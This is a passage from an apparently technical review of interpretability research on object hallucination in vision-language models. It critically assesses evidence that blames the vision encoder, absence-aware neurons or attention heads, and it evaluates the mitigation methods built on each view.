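*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traced hallucination to the vision encoder with three observations on LLaVA-1.5. The model hallucinated more often when the largest norm among its visual tokens was far above the average. Small adversarial changes to the pixels sharply lowered its F1 score on POPE. Given random noise instead of images, the model still often answered "yes" to questions about cars, chairs and tables.

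They take the noise result as a sign that CLIP produces the features of common objects whatever the input. But a language model biased toward chairs would also answer "yes" when nothing in the image contradicts that answer, so the result is consistent with either explanation. Their remedy subtracts the average features of 32 noise images from those of the real image. With two further changes, it lowered CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 from 48.8 to 36.6 percent and CHAIR-I from 14.2 to 10.3 percent. One of those changes acts on the output probabilities, so the full gain can't be treated as evidence about the encoder.

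*SDCD* (2026) suggests that encoders rely on patches of local texture when they lack reliable information about overall shape. A patch of pale fur could then suggest a dog even though the animal is shaped like a sheep. Ren and colleagues instead blamed the language model, because CLIP alone was right on 83 percent of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. However, most of those errors were missed objects rather than hallucinated ones.

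### Splitting an image into sparse features

To find individual units, Lyu and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 64 sparse features for every coordinate of a CLIP vector and keeps about 20 of them active at a time. The vector that it passes on to the language model is a sum over the active ones:

$$\hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T} z(v) + b = b + \sum_j z_j(v)\, d_j.$$

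Each active feature $j$ adds its direction $d_j$, the $j$-th row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, in proportion to its activation $z_j(v)$. If feature $j$ represents dogs, lowering $z_j$ removes some of the dog direction from the image representation before the language model processes it.

Lyu and colleagues labelled features by looking at the 16 images that activated each one most. One feature responds to corn, another to oranges and a third to dogs in Christmas hats. They then listed the 20 most active features for each MSCOCO image. Ten of the 65,000 features were on every list. These always-active features respond to general textures and areas of colour, while the others, which they call image-specific, respond to recognisable content.

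Next they added increasing amounts of noise to the images and measured how far the list changed:

$$\Delta_K(v, \tilde{v}) = 1 - \frac{|z(v) \cap z(\tilde{v})|}{K}.$$

Here $z(v)$ and $z(\tilde{v})$ are the sets of the $K$ most active features for the clean and the noisy image. If 14 of 20 features are on both lists, the change ratio is 0.3. As the noise increased, LLaVA-1.5 made more mistakes on POPE and the ratio rose. The image-specific features changed a lot, while the always-active ones hardly changed.

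Lyu and colleagues infer that disrupted image-specific features cause hallucinations. The correlation between disruption and hallucination is weak support for this, because noise damages the whole image, and almost any measure of that damage would rise with the errors. The stability of the always-active features is also unsurprising, because the researchers chose them for appearing on every list.

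Errors under noise may also differ in kind from ordinary hallucinations. In one example, noise is added to a photograph of a camera, and the activation of the camera feature falls from 10.6 at noise step 100 to 0.8 at step 999. LLaVA-1.5 first describes a black Konica Minolta, later a Nikon, then only a lens, and finally a colourful object with a patterned surface. The last description is fairly accurate, since the image is presumably almost all noise by then. The Nikon is the clearest invention, and it appears at step 400, when the camera feature's activation is still 94 percent of its value at step 100.

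### Zeroing the features

A more direct test was to set chosen features to zero and repeat the POPE questions in the random setting. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 in the same way as for FADE.

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 | Says "yes" to present objects | Says "yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63 | 84.99 | 87% | 18% |
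| Always-active | 84.68 | 85.08 | 87% | 18% |
| Image-specific | 63.08 | 57.36 | 50% | 24% |
| Random | 84.31 | 84.65 | 87% | 18% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are "the primary drivers of hallucinations". But removing these features mainly stops the model from recognising objects that are present. Missed objects account for about 87 percent of the lost accuracy, and the "yes" rate for absent objects rises by only six points.

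The test shows that LLaVA-1.5 needs these features to answer questions about an image, which was to be expected because they distinguish one image from another. It doesn't show that the features are faulty when the model hallucinates on an intact image.

The random features are also an easy comparison, because most of them were already inactive. It would be more informative to zero features that are just as active but irrelevant to the question, such as the grass feature when the question is about a dog.

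### The dog, the apple and the fork

Individual cases bear more directly on the claim, because researchers suppress a feature for the object that the model hallucinated. One photograph shows two people walking with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA-1.5 described the sheep correctly, but it also answered "yes" when asked whether there was a dog. The sheep features were the most active, but a dog feature was active too. When Lyu and colleagues suppressed the dog feature, the answer changed to "no".

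Another picture shows a bowl of fruit with a black apple, which the model called red. A feature for red strawberries was more active than the apple features. The model answered "black" when the researchers suppressed the strawberry feature, and also when they amplified two apple features instead. A simple language prior would not explain the second result, since a stronger signal for "apple" should make "red" more likely. But if the bowl also contained strawberries, the strawberry feature was correctly active, and the model's mistake was to assign their colour to the apple.

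In two more cases, suppressing a single feature stopped the model from hallucinating a tennis ball in a picture of a player and a fork in a picture of a dining table. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the fork feature was active because forks so often appear on dining tables. If so, the vision encoder has its own prior. CLIP could have learned to associate tables with forks from captioned photographs, as a language model does from text. The two views would then agree that a learned association causes the hallucination and differ only about whether it is in the vision encoder or the language model.

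These cases are illustrations, and nothing indicates how often the method fails on other hallucinations. The interventions also do more than turn a feature off. In the sheep picture, the researchers set the dog feature to −10 rather than zero. Feature values in this autoencoder are never negative, so the change removed the dog direction and added its opposite.

The same technique works on real objects. Setting one dog feature to −100 removed a dog from the description of a picture that did contain one, and chairs disappeared at −30. In a complex scene, setting three dog features to −10 each was enough to remove the dog. Raising one dog feature to 50 made the model mention a dog in a picture of birds. A busier scene required a value of 500, whereas most strongly active features have values between 5 and 15. These features clearly influence whether the model mentions a dog, so their influence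 in the sheep picture is not evidence that the dog feature was wrongly active there.

The sheep case also complicates the diagnosis, because the dog feature depends only on the image and so was just as active when the model wrote its correct description. It led to an error only once the question mentioned a dog.

### Contrastive Neuron Steering

Choosing features by hand is impractical, so Lyu and colleagues automated the correction. Contrastive Neuron Steering passes both the clean image $v$ and a noisy copy $v'$ through the encoder and the autoencoder, then subtracts the activations:

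$$\Delta z = z(v) - z(v').$$

It sets $\Delta z_i$ to zero for the always-active features and adds the rest to the clean activations:

$$\tilde{z} = z(v) + \lambda\, \Delta z.$$

Suppose the sheep feature has an activation of 8 in the clean image and 3 in the noisy one. With $\lambda = 1$, the value that worked best, the method raises the clean-image activation to 13. It lowers the activation of a feature that is active only in the noisy image.

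The method does not check whether a feature is correct. If the dog feature in the sheep picture also weakens under noise, the method will amplify it along with the sheep feature. The method therefore handles disrupted features better than spurious ones, but all the cases of invented objects involved spurious features.

The individual features also matter less than the name suggests. If the method did not exempt the always-active features, the vector it passes on would be

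$$W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\big(z(v) + \lambda\,[z(v) - z(v')]\big) + b = \hat{v} + \lambda\,(\hat{v} - \hat{v}').$$

This is the rebuilt clean image pushed away from the rebuilt noisy image, and calculating it requires no decision about any single feature. When Lyu and colleagues tested this version, it lowered CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 from 55.1 to 52.4 percent. Exempting the ten always-active features lowered it further to 51.2 percent, so about 70 percent of the gain comes from the plain contrast. They do not compare it with the same contrast on CLIP's original features, which would show whether the autoencoder contributes anything else.

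*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for CLIP, showing that amplifying all of an image's active sparse features moves the image away from the autoencoder's average. This raised image classification accuracy by up to 4.12 points. In a test meant to find the upper limit, amplifying only selected features raised it by up to 21.44 points. The paper concludes that the features most important for rebuilding an image need not be the most useful for the task.

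For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results of Contrastive Neuron Steering are as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE random, accuracy / F1 | 84.63 / 84.99 | 87.76 / 87.89 |
| POPE popular, accuracy / F1 | 81.33 / 82.33 | 84.70 / 85.56 |
| POPE adversarial, accuracy / F1 | 75.87 / 78.27 | 79.16 / 81.52 |
| CHAIR-S / CHAIR-I | 55.1 / 16.4 | 51.2 / 14.8 |
| AMBER CHAIR / Hal / Cog | 7.8 / 36.4 / 4.2 | 7.1 / 34.7 / 3.9 |
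| AMBER Cover | 51.0 | 52.4 |

The gains are consistent and also appear in four other models. On AMBER, the captions contain fewer invented objects and slightly more of the real ones, so the improvement does not come simply from describing less.

On POPE, the "yes" rate for absent objects drops from 18 to 13 percent in the random setting and from 24 to 21 percent in the popular one, but only from 35 to 34 percent in the adversarial one, which asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture. About three-quarters of the adversarial gain comes from real objects that the model no longer misses. In this setting, a clearer image helps the model recognise what is there but hardly stops it from reporting absent objects.

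The model here samples its words, as it did in the tests of NoLan, so part of the gain may again come from making it pick the most probable word more often. Even with steering, it is less accurate in all three settings than the unmodified model that Guo and colleagues tested, which always picks the most probable word.

### Erasing an object from the visual tokens

The idea of correcting the image rather than the text is older than this use of sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, removed objects from the visual tokens inside the language model. Their method, ProjectAway, takes the model's internal vector $t$ for a word such as "fork". It then changes every visual token $k$ that points partly in the same direction:

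$$k' = k - \alpha\, \frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the token's component along the fork direction. The LLaVA-1.5 experiments used $\alpha = 3.5$, which reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times its original length.

They tested this on objects that the model had mentioned in captions of 5,000 MSCOCO images. Erasing a hallucinated object removed it from LLaVA-1.5's caption 86.0 percent of the time, while erasing a real object removed it only 6.9 percent of the time. For InstructBLIP the rates were 83.3 and 16.2 percent. This is better evidence about causes than the zeroing test because the images were clean, the hallucinations were ordinary, and the edit changed only visual tokens.

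When Jiang and colleagues erased all the hallucinated objects in each image together, 72.8 percent of them disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's captions, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell only from 4,372 to 3,348. About 1,200 of the original ones remained, so the new captions must have contained roughly 2,000 others. The number of real objects hardly changed. Erasing the traces of particular absent objects apparently does little to reduce the model's general tendency to name objects that aren't there.

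The result also doesn't show that the fault is in the encoder. The edit to LLaVA-1.5 is made at layer 19 of the language model. The visual tokens come before the question and the caption, so they can't have picked up "fork" from that text, but the language model's own layers could have added it. Jiang and colleagues also found that hallucinated objects show up more weakly in the visual tokens than real ones do. That may be why they are easier to erase, and it fits poorly with the idea of abnormally strong features. The model may also have been less sure of these objects from the start, so that any small intervention would have removed them.

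To use the method without knowing which objects are false, Jiang and colleagues apply the logit lens to the visual tokens and take each object's highest probability across all tokens and layers. For LLaVA-1.5, they erase objects whose highest probability is below 0.1. With this version of the method, the model hallucinated 444 objects on 500 images, compared with 583 for the unedited model under the same search procedure.

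Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, attribute hallucination to the connector between the vision encoder and the language model. They compare the average visual token with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. If a few words match far better than the rest, they regard the connector as overconfident in irrelevant features. They retrain the connector with added noise, using more noise when the match is concentrated on a few words. This lowered CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 from 47.8 to 18.4 percent.

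Ordinary retraining on the same data, without the noise, already lowered the hallucination rate to 26.7 percent. By the paper's own measurements, such retraining makes the connector more overconfident. Since hallucination fell while overconfidence rose, overconfidence can't be the main explanation, even if reducing it helps.

### Sparse features inside the language model

Another group applied a sparse autoencoder to the language model itself. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, used one that other researchers had trained on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They had the model caption 4,000 MSCOCO images and saved its state whenever it wrote an object word. After balancing real and hallucinated objects they had 1,784 samples. For each sparse feature $j$ they compared how often it was active in the two groups:

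$$s_j = f_j^{\text{hall}} - f_j^{\text{faithful}}.$$

The feature with the highest score became the hallucination feature, and the one with the lowest became the faithfulness feature. A classifier that used both was right 72.99 percent of the time on held-out samples, while classifiers that used random features were right about half the time.

Their method, SSL, then adds the faithfulness direction to the visual tokens and subtracts the hallucination direction from the caption written so far:

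$$x_{\text{visual}} \leftarrow x_{\text{visual}} + \gamma\, \frac{\lVert x_{\text{visual}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{faithful}} \rVert}\, d_{\text{faithful}}, \qquad x_{\text{text}} \leftarrow x_{\text{text}} - \gamma\, \frac{\lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{hall}} \rVert}\, d_{\text{hall}}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the state, so at 0.6 the vector is 60 percent as long as the state. The method adds this vector whether or not the feature was active, so it differs from suppressing a unit that has misfired. *NeuronEye* (2026) criticises SSL and a similar method, SAVE, for choosing their features in advance and using the same ones for every question.

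| Model | Layer | $\gamma$ | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 16 | 0.6 | 29.60 → 25.20 | 8.03 → 6.46 | 89.10 → 89.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 | 0.8 | 49.44 → 41.08 | 14.19 → 12.02 | 84.99 → 85.44 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8 | 0.2 | 45.44 → 38.52 | 13.07 → 11.45 | 85.37 → 85.16 |

Steering clearly improves captions but barely improves yes-or-no answers. Steering in the opposite direction increased hallucinations in captions from all three models, which is some evidence that the directions are meaningful. But Hua and colleagues tested random features only as predictors and never steered with them, and CHAIR can also fall because a model is breaking down. At $\gamma = 0.6$, only 0.76 percent of InstructBLIP's captions contained a hallucinated object, but the captions were nearly four times as long as before, and the two CHAIR scores together imply that they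 mentioned almost no objects. Even at the chosen strength, GPT-4o's average accuracy rating for LLaVA-1.5's answers to a separate set of questions fell from 5.33 to 4.72 out of 10.

The main problem with using these features to locate the cause of hallucination is that they come from layer 25, at the position where the model writes a word. By then, the state combines the image with the text so far and whatever the language model has added. A feature that is more active for hallucinated words could therefore reflect faulty visual information, a strong prior or uncertainty.

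### Hallucinations on clean images

A test on ordinary images gives the visual view its best support. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified the parts of the image that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to most as it writes a hallucinated object, masked them, and had the model describe the image again. Masking removed about two-thirds of the hallucinations over 500 images. In these cases the masked area was often blurred or ambiguous, such as a dark rectangle that the model had called a cell phone. In the remaining third, the model still named the object but attended to another part of the image. The paper attributes these cases to priors about the scene, such as when the model reports a microwave in a kitchen without one.

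The split suggests that both views are partly right, though two-thirds may overstate the visual share. Masking any part of an image changes the caption, and the new caption may omit the false object simply because it describes other things. The figure would be more informative if compared with the result of masking an equally large area elsewhere in the image.

Even the visual cases don't quite fit the spurious-feature account. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image areas the model attended to, they could decode real objects there but not hallucinated ones. The patch behind the false cell phone, for example, did not decode as a phone. This suggests that the visual evidence was unclear and the language model may have filled it in from its priors, rather than that the encoder produced a strong phone signal.

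Other measurements suggest that the image representation is often good enough. *Revisit What You See* (2025) found that models writing captions gave real objects a higher probability on average than hallucinated ones, and that removing the visual tokens reversed the order. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states judged an object's presence with 94.92 percent accuracy, compared with 80.79 percent for the model's own answers. If both figures refer to the same questions, the classifiers were right on at least 73 percent of those that the model got wrong, so the information needed for the right answer had reached the language model in most of those cases.

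## The view that the model registers the absent object but does not use the signal

If the right answer is often readable inside a model that gives the wrong one, some part of the network may respond to the mismatch between words and picture without having much effect on the answer. Kim and colleagues looked for such a response in the feed-forward neurons of LLaVA-1.5 and found neurons whose activation depends on whether a word has a counterpart in the image. They named these visual absence-aware neurons. The neurons work against hallucination, so on this view the model hallucinates because they have too little influence.

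### Questions about things that are not in the picture

The study uses a purpose-built dataset, VA-QA, with 600 pairs of photographs. The photographs in each pair differ in only one of the subject, the verb or the object. For example, a dog lies on a meadow in one photograph and on a bed in the other. Each photograph comes with a yes-or-no question that fits it and another that fits its partner, for a total of 2,400 questions. There is also an open question that doesn't reveal the answer, such as "What is the dog lying on?"

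LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.6 percent of the open questions correctly but only 71.5 percent of the yes-or-no questions. The whole drop comes from the half of the yes-or-no questions that name something absent from the picture. The model answered 48.0 percent of those correctly, compared with 95.2 percent of the other half.

These figures imply that the model often had the information it needed. If they cover the same images, then for at least two images in five the model could identify what was there and still accepted the false alternative. For instance, it would place the dog on a bed but also accept that the dog was on a meadow. A general bias towards "yes" may be part of the reason, since the model answered "yes" to about 74 percent of the questions although half called for "no".

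### Scoring a neuron by overlap

Kim and colleagues searched for the neurons by recording every neuron's activation $a_i$ as the model processed the word that distinguishes the two pictures, such as "bed". For each neuron, they collected one set of values for words that matched the image and another for words that did not, using only questions that the model had answered correctly.

They sorted both sets into bins and measured their overlap with a standard statistic, the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If $p_k$ is the share of present words whose activation falls in bin $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of absent words, the neuron's sensitivity score is

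$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}.$$

The sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no bin in common. Suppose there are three bins, for low, medium and high activation. A neuron's values fall into them in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for present words and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for absent words. The overlap is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.1} + \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.2646 + 0.2449 + 0.2449 \approx 0.754,$$

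so the score is about 0.246.

A neuron that is more active for present words gets the same score as one that is more active for absent words by the same amount. The score also leaves out the vector $m_i$ that the neuron adds to the running state, so a high score does not show that the neuron affects the answer.

The highest scores were in the middle layers, where the neurons were strongly active for words absent from the image and weakly active for words present in it. They seemed to respond to whether a word matched the image rather than to the word. Their activations differed more when the same word was present in one image and absent from another than when two different words were both present or both absent.

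*What is Missing?* (2026) shows that neural networks encode absent concepts, and that common explanation methods often miss them. In one example, a unit responds to left-to-right motion only when there is no right-to-left motion, but these methods highlight only the left-to-right motion.

### Zeroing and doubling 900 neurons

Kim and colleagues then took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 8 to 16, about 0.26 percent of the model's neurons. They multiplied these neurons' activations by zero or by two, but only at words with some content, leaving out punctuation and template phrases.

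| Change | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 48.0 |
| Zero 900 random neurons | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Zero 900 absence-aware neurons | 96.0 | 41.5 |
| Double 900 random neurons | 95.2 | 47.7 |
| Double 900 absence-aware neurons | 95.2 | 50.5 |

Zeroing the selected neurons lowers the score by 6.5 points on questions that name an absent object, while zeroing random neurons makes almost no difference. So the selected neurons have some effect on the answer, in the expected direction.

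Zeroing the neurons removed about 14 percent of the model's correct "no" answers and about 17 percent of its mistaken ones, although the second figure rests on few cases. That result alone could mean that the neurons simply favour the word "no". The effect of doubling them is harder to explain that way, because accuracy improved on the "no" questions and stayed the same on the "yes" questions. But the gain is only 2.5 points, and Kim and colleagues measured it on the dataset they had used to choose the neurons.

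Kim and colleagues plotted the neurons' activation against the probability of the answer "no" and found high activation for absent words whether or not the model answered correctly. When the model was wrong, the probability of "no" stayed low even though the neurons responded.

The signal could get lost between positions. These neurons respond at the word "meadow", but the model forms its answer at the end of the question. Attention has to carry the signal from the first position to the second, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether it does.

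### How a search can pick the wrong neurons

Suppressing these neurons makes hallucination worse, yet any method that looks for "hallucination neurons" by comparing right and wrong answers could select them. At LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VA-QA, about 92 percent of the wrong answers are to questions that name something absent, compared with about 34 percent of the right ones. A neuron that was active on all of those questions and no others would therefore be active far more often when the model hallucinates. A simple search would rank it as a likely cause, even though zeroing it would remove one of the model's few defences against hallucination.

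The same problem exists for larger units. Liu and colleagues compared the effects of whole attention and feed-forward sublayers on right and wrong answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, and found clear differences for 26 sublayers. Fourteen had a larger effect on right answers and 12 on hallucinated ones, and only the sign of the difference separated the two groups.

Zeroing the group tied to right answers lowered accuracy to 50 or 51 percent in all five models, no better than guessing. In four of the five, the hallucination rate also fell to zero, because those models answered "no" to every question.

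### A detector that overrules the answer

Since changing the neurons had little effect, Kim and colleagues used them as input to a separate classifier. For each word, the classifier takes the activations of all neurons whose score exceeds a threshold and predicts whether the word is absent from the image. They tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. They describe the classifier as linear, but their implementation has a hidden layer of 128 units, so it can combine activations nonlinearly.

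The researchers trained the classifier only on questions the model had answered correctly. For LLaVA-1.5, it classified 97.6 percent of these questions correctly. Always choosing "present" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because the model gets so many more of the "yes" questions right.

For yes-or-no questions, the detector replaces the model's answer with "no" if it flags any word in the question as absent, and with "yes" otherwise. On VA-QA, this raised accuracy on the "no" questions from 48.0 to 77.5 percent and lowered it on the "yes" questions from 95.2 to 89.5 percent, for an overall accuracy of 83.5 percent.

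At least 57 percent of the "no" questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong must now have the right answer. The classifier was not trained on any of those questions, so the activations carry information about absence even when the model fails. The detector also makes LLaVA-1.5 reject more absent objects on POPE, though the model then affirms fewer real ones. On questions about relations between objects, the detector improves results modestly.

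The override rule is wrong for some questions. The correct answer to "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" is "yes" for a picture of an empty hanger, although no clothes are visible. Kim and colleagues wrote a separate set of such questions, and the method was right on 90 percent of them with LLaVA-1.5, so it apparently does not flag every word that has no counterpart in the image.

Captions need a different procedure because the words to check don't exist in advance. The neurons can respond to a word only after the model has written it and taken it as input for the next step. If the detector flags the word, the procedure goes back one step, rules that word out and takes the next most probable one. If this happens twice within five tokens, the procedure goes back further.

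In a caption, the signal comes too late to prevent the word that triggers it. It could only affect the text that follows, and a fluent caption rarely includes a correction. The signal also weakens as the text grows, so Kim and colleagues hide all but the most recent sentence when they read the neurons. The rollback reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions only slightly.

### Why the detector gains more than the neurons

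Doubling the neurons raised overall accuracy on VA-QA by just over one point, while the detector raised it by about twelve. The detector's larger gain shows that a classifier can detect absence from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses them, because the classifier has its own weights and sets the answer directly. The neurons can influence the answer only through the vectors they add to the running state, and only if later layers respond to those vectors.

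The small effect of zeroing doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the signal either, because other neurons may carry copies of the same information. Liu and colleagues found much redundancy of this kind among whole components. When they restored all the components of a pathway together, the effect averaged 32 percent of the sum of their separate effects. If information about absence has as many copies, removing 900 neurons would leave most of them in place. Doubling is an imprecise way to strengthen the signal, because it amplifies the neurons at every content word, whether or not the object is there.

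Several other studies report the same gap between reading and changing:

- Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head, and the best in each model told right answers from hallucinations 82 to 90 percent of the time. Steering the models along the directions that the classifiers had learned cut the hallucination rate by 11 points in one model but by only half a point in two others.
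- In text-only models, zeroing the neurons that predict hallucination changed its rate by 0.2 percentage points in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), and steering along directions that detect it corrected nothing in *Detection Without Correction* (2026).

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* attributes the gap between its classifiers and the model's own answers to the output layer, but the information could just as well be lost before it reaches that layer. The classifiers achieve their 94.92 percent using an average over the image positions, whereas the output layer uses only the last position of the text.

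*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can register depth without using it. A Qwen model had to say which object was closer in scenes with a misleading vertical cue. The correct order could be read from its representations of the objects in 99.0 percent of cases, but it answered correctly in only 42.8 percent. In rendered scenes generally, classifiers applied to the position where the model forms its answer could barely identify the closer object, yet they could predict the letter of the correct option up to 91.3 percent of the time. Whether information seems readable therefore depends on which label the classifier is trained to predict.

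Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses the signal, by patching states in their counting task. In the middle layers, where the true count was often readable, copying the final-position state from the edited picture's run into the unedited picture's run hardly changed the output. Just before layer 27, the copy moved the edited count's lead by 0.067, compared with 0.301 at the final layer, which is the full effect of the edit. This supports the idea that the information is present but has little influence. However, the test changes only one position, and later attention steps could still draw on the image positions, which came from the unedited picture.

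Liu and colleagues interpret the reversal of the visual grounding components on hallucinated answers less hopefully, as a sign that the model's expectations have taken over the visual representations themselves. If so, those components may contain no intact signal to recover. A few neurons inside them could still register the object's absence without this showing up in a measurement of the whole sublayer.

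### The model's own answer as a detector

A detector for absent objects may not need special neurons. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) interrupts a caption whenever it first mentions an object, shows the model the image without the caption, and asks whether the object is there. The models answered no for 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had hallucinated. This is probably the plainest evidence for the view, because the same model with the same image gives a better answer when asked directly than when writing a caption.

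The probability of "yes" is more informative than the answer itself. A randomly chosen real object got a higher probability than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 90 to 95 percent of the time. But the useful cut-off can be far above one half. To reject the most doubtful 35 percent of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

It is unclear how much of the detector's twelve-point gain comes from the absence-aware neurons it is built on. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too readily on VA-QA, so a stricter cut-off on the model's probability of "yes" might have corrected many of the same errors without reading any neurons. Kim and colleagues compare the detector with the model's ordinary answers, but not with such a cut-off.

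Hidden states do seem to add information beyond the model's own "yes" probability. Wang and Lai compared objects to which a model gave similar "yes" probabilities. The remaining differences in probability ranked real objects above hallucinated ones only 50 to 77 percent of the time, and adding a classifier on the hidden states raised this to between 65 and 86 percent. They also ran a test on 500 images, rejecting about a fifth of all mentions. LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects fell from 431 to 210 with the model's probability alone, and to 183 with the hidden states as well, so most of the benefit came from asking the model directly about each object. The classifier worked best about halfway up the network, slightly above the layers that Kim and colleagues altered.

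Wang and Lai also go back and ban rejected objects, but found that models often named the same object again using a synonym, a misspelling or a split word. They therefore check each new word against a table of alternative forms. Banning a single token, as Kim and colleagues do, does not prevent these repeats.

### False premises in newer models

Newer models also fail on objects they can recognise as absent. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired an object in each of 258 images with an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. When asked directly, ten models correctly said the lookalike was absent 78 percent of the time. When the question assumed it was present, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", they rejected the premise only 44 percent of the time.

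Reasoning before answering made this worse. The five models that the researchers tested both ways rejected the premise 61 percent of the time without reasoning and 40 percent with it. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors concerned lookalikes that the same model had said were absent when asked directly. Random errors would show a similar pattern, because the models had correctly said that about four-fifths of all the lookalikes were absent. Still, failure to recognise that the object was absent cannot explain most of these errors.

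In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its written reasoning, the model confidently states that there is no license plate, continues "But I have to answer the question", and considers which nearby sign the user might mean. It then answers that the license plate is to the right. The model registers that the object is absent but does not use this in its answer. The question probably contributes to the error, since it offers only two choices and both are wrong.

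## The view that attention heads and wider pathways are responsible

The main argument for studying units larger than neurons is that a model can encode an object's absence at one word and form its answer at another, and only attention can carry the information between them. Another is that other parts of the network may hold the same information as any small set of neurons.

Researchers who take this view disagree about how much of the model is responsible for object hallucination. Some attribute it to a few attention heads, others to pathways made up of dozens of whole sublayers.

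### Heads that make invented objects more likely

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 MSCOCO images. For each invented object in the captions, they set one component's output to zero and measured how much the probability of that word fell. With $m$ invented words $y_t$, the influence of component $c$ is

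$$I_c = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t} \left[ P(y_t) - P_{\setminus c}(y_t) \right],$$

where $P_{\setminus c}$ is the probability without the component. On average, removing an attention sublayer had 3.5 times the effect of removing a feed-forward layer.

This result and Guo and colleagues' finding that right and wrong answers differ mainly in the feed-forward layers could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues measured only each sublayer's direct effect on the answer. Removing attention also changes the input to every later feed-forward layer, so some of the effect credited to attention passes through those layers. In addition, the 3.5 covers only invented words, and attention may matter more for every word, invented or not, because without it a position gets no new information from the image or the caption.

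For single heads, Yang and colleagues used a stricter score, the head's influence on invented words minus its influence on other words. If removing a head lowers the probability of invented words by 0.006 and of other words by 0.002, the head scores 0.004. They called the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,024 heads "hallucination heads". Most are in the middle and later layers.

These heads give 4.75 times as much attention to the question and the caption so far as to the image. They also seem to come from Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built on. Given the same text, the top hallucination head distributes its attention over the caption much as it did in Vicuna (a cosine similarity of 0.84), while the similarity for the lowest-ranked head is 0.63. But attention to text is not enough to make a head harmful, since one head in layer 31 also relies heavily on text and has no particular influence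 on hallucination.

To reduce hallucination, Yang and colleagues check each of the 20 heads before every new token. If a head gives more than 40 percent of its attention to the question and caption, they set that part of its attention to zero for that step. A second method retrains the top 30 heads and the output layer while penalizing the heads' attention to text.

| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
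|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| Cut text attention in the top 20 heads | 29.6 | 8.0 |
| Retrain the top 30 heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| Retrain 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| Retrain all parameters | 56.3 | 15.6 |

The first method reduces hallucination by a factor of about 1.7, far more than FADE does in captions. The choice of heads matters, since retraining random ones made the captions slightly worse. Choosing the 20 heads by their influence on invented words alone, without the subtraction, lowered CHAIR-S only to 41.8 percent. A stricter control would use heads that, like the one in layer 31, rely just as much on text but don't promote hallucination.

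The method barely changes the captions' BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human captions, and human raters scored their quality 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without the method. Neither score measures recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, so part of the gain could come from naming fewer objects.

### Real and invented objects get equal attention

Models appear to invent objects even while attending to the image, although hallucination heads that attend mostly to text suggest that inattention to the image is the cause. Wang and colleagues, whose masking test traced about two-thirds of hallucinations to unclear parts of the picture, measured the share of attention the model gave to the image as it wrote each word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share was highest in layers 20 to 27. Within those layers, it did not differ significantly between real and invented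 objects, and it was higher for both than for words that name no object. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

This result is compatible with hallucination heads existing, because Yang and colleagues compared heads with one another, whereas this test compared words. Twenty of the 1,024 heads could also behave differently on invented objects without shifting the average much. Yang and colleagues also found that increasing the heads' attention to the image did not reduce hallucination, which is consistent with this result.

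*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* seems to disagree, since it reports frequent hallucinations when the visual contribution is low relative to the textual one. But that ratio can fall while attention to the image stays the same, because attention can shift to the question and caption from the system prompt, the fixed text that precedes the conversation.

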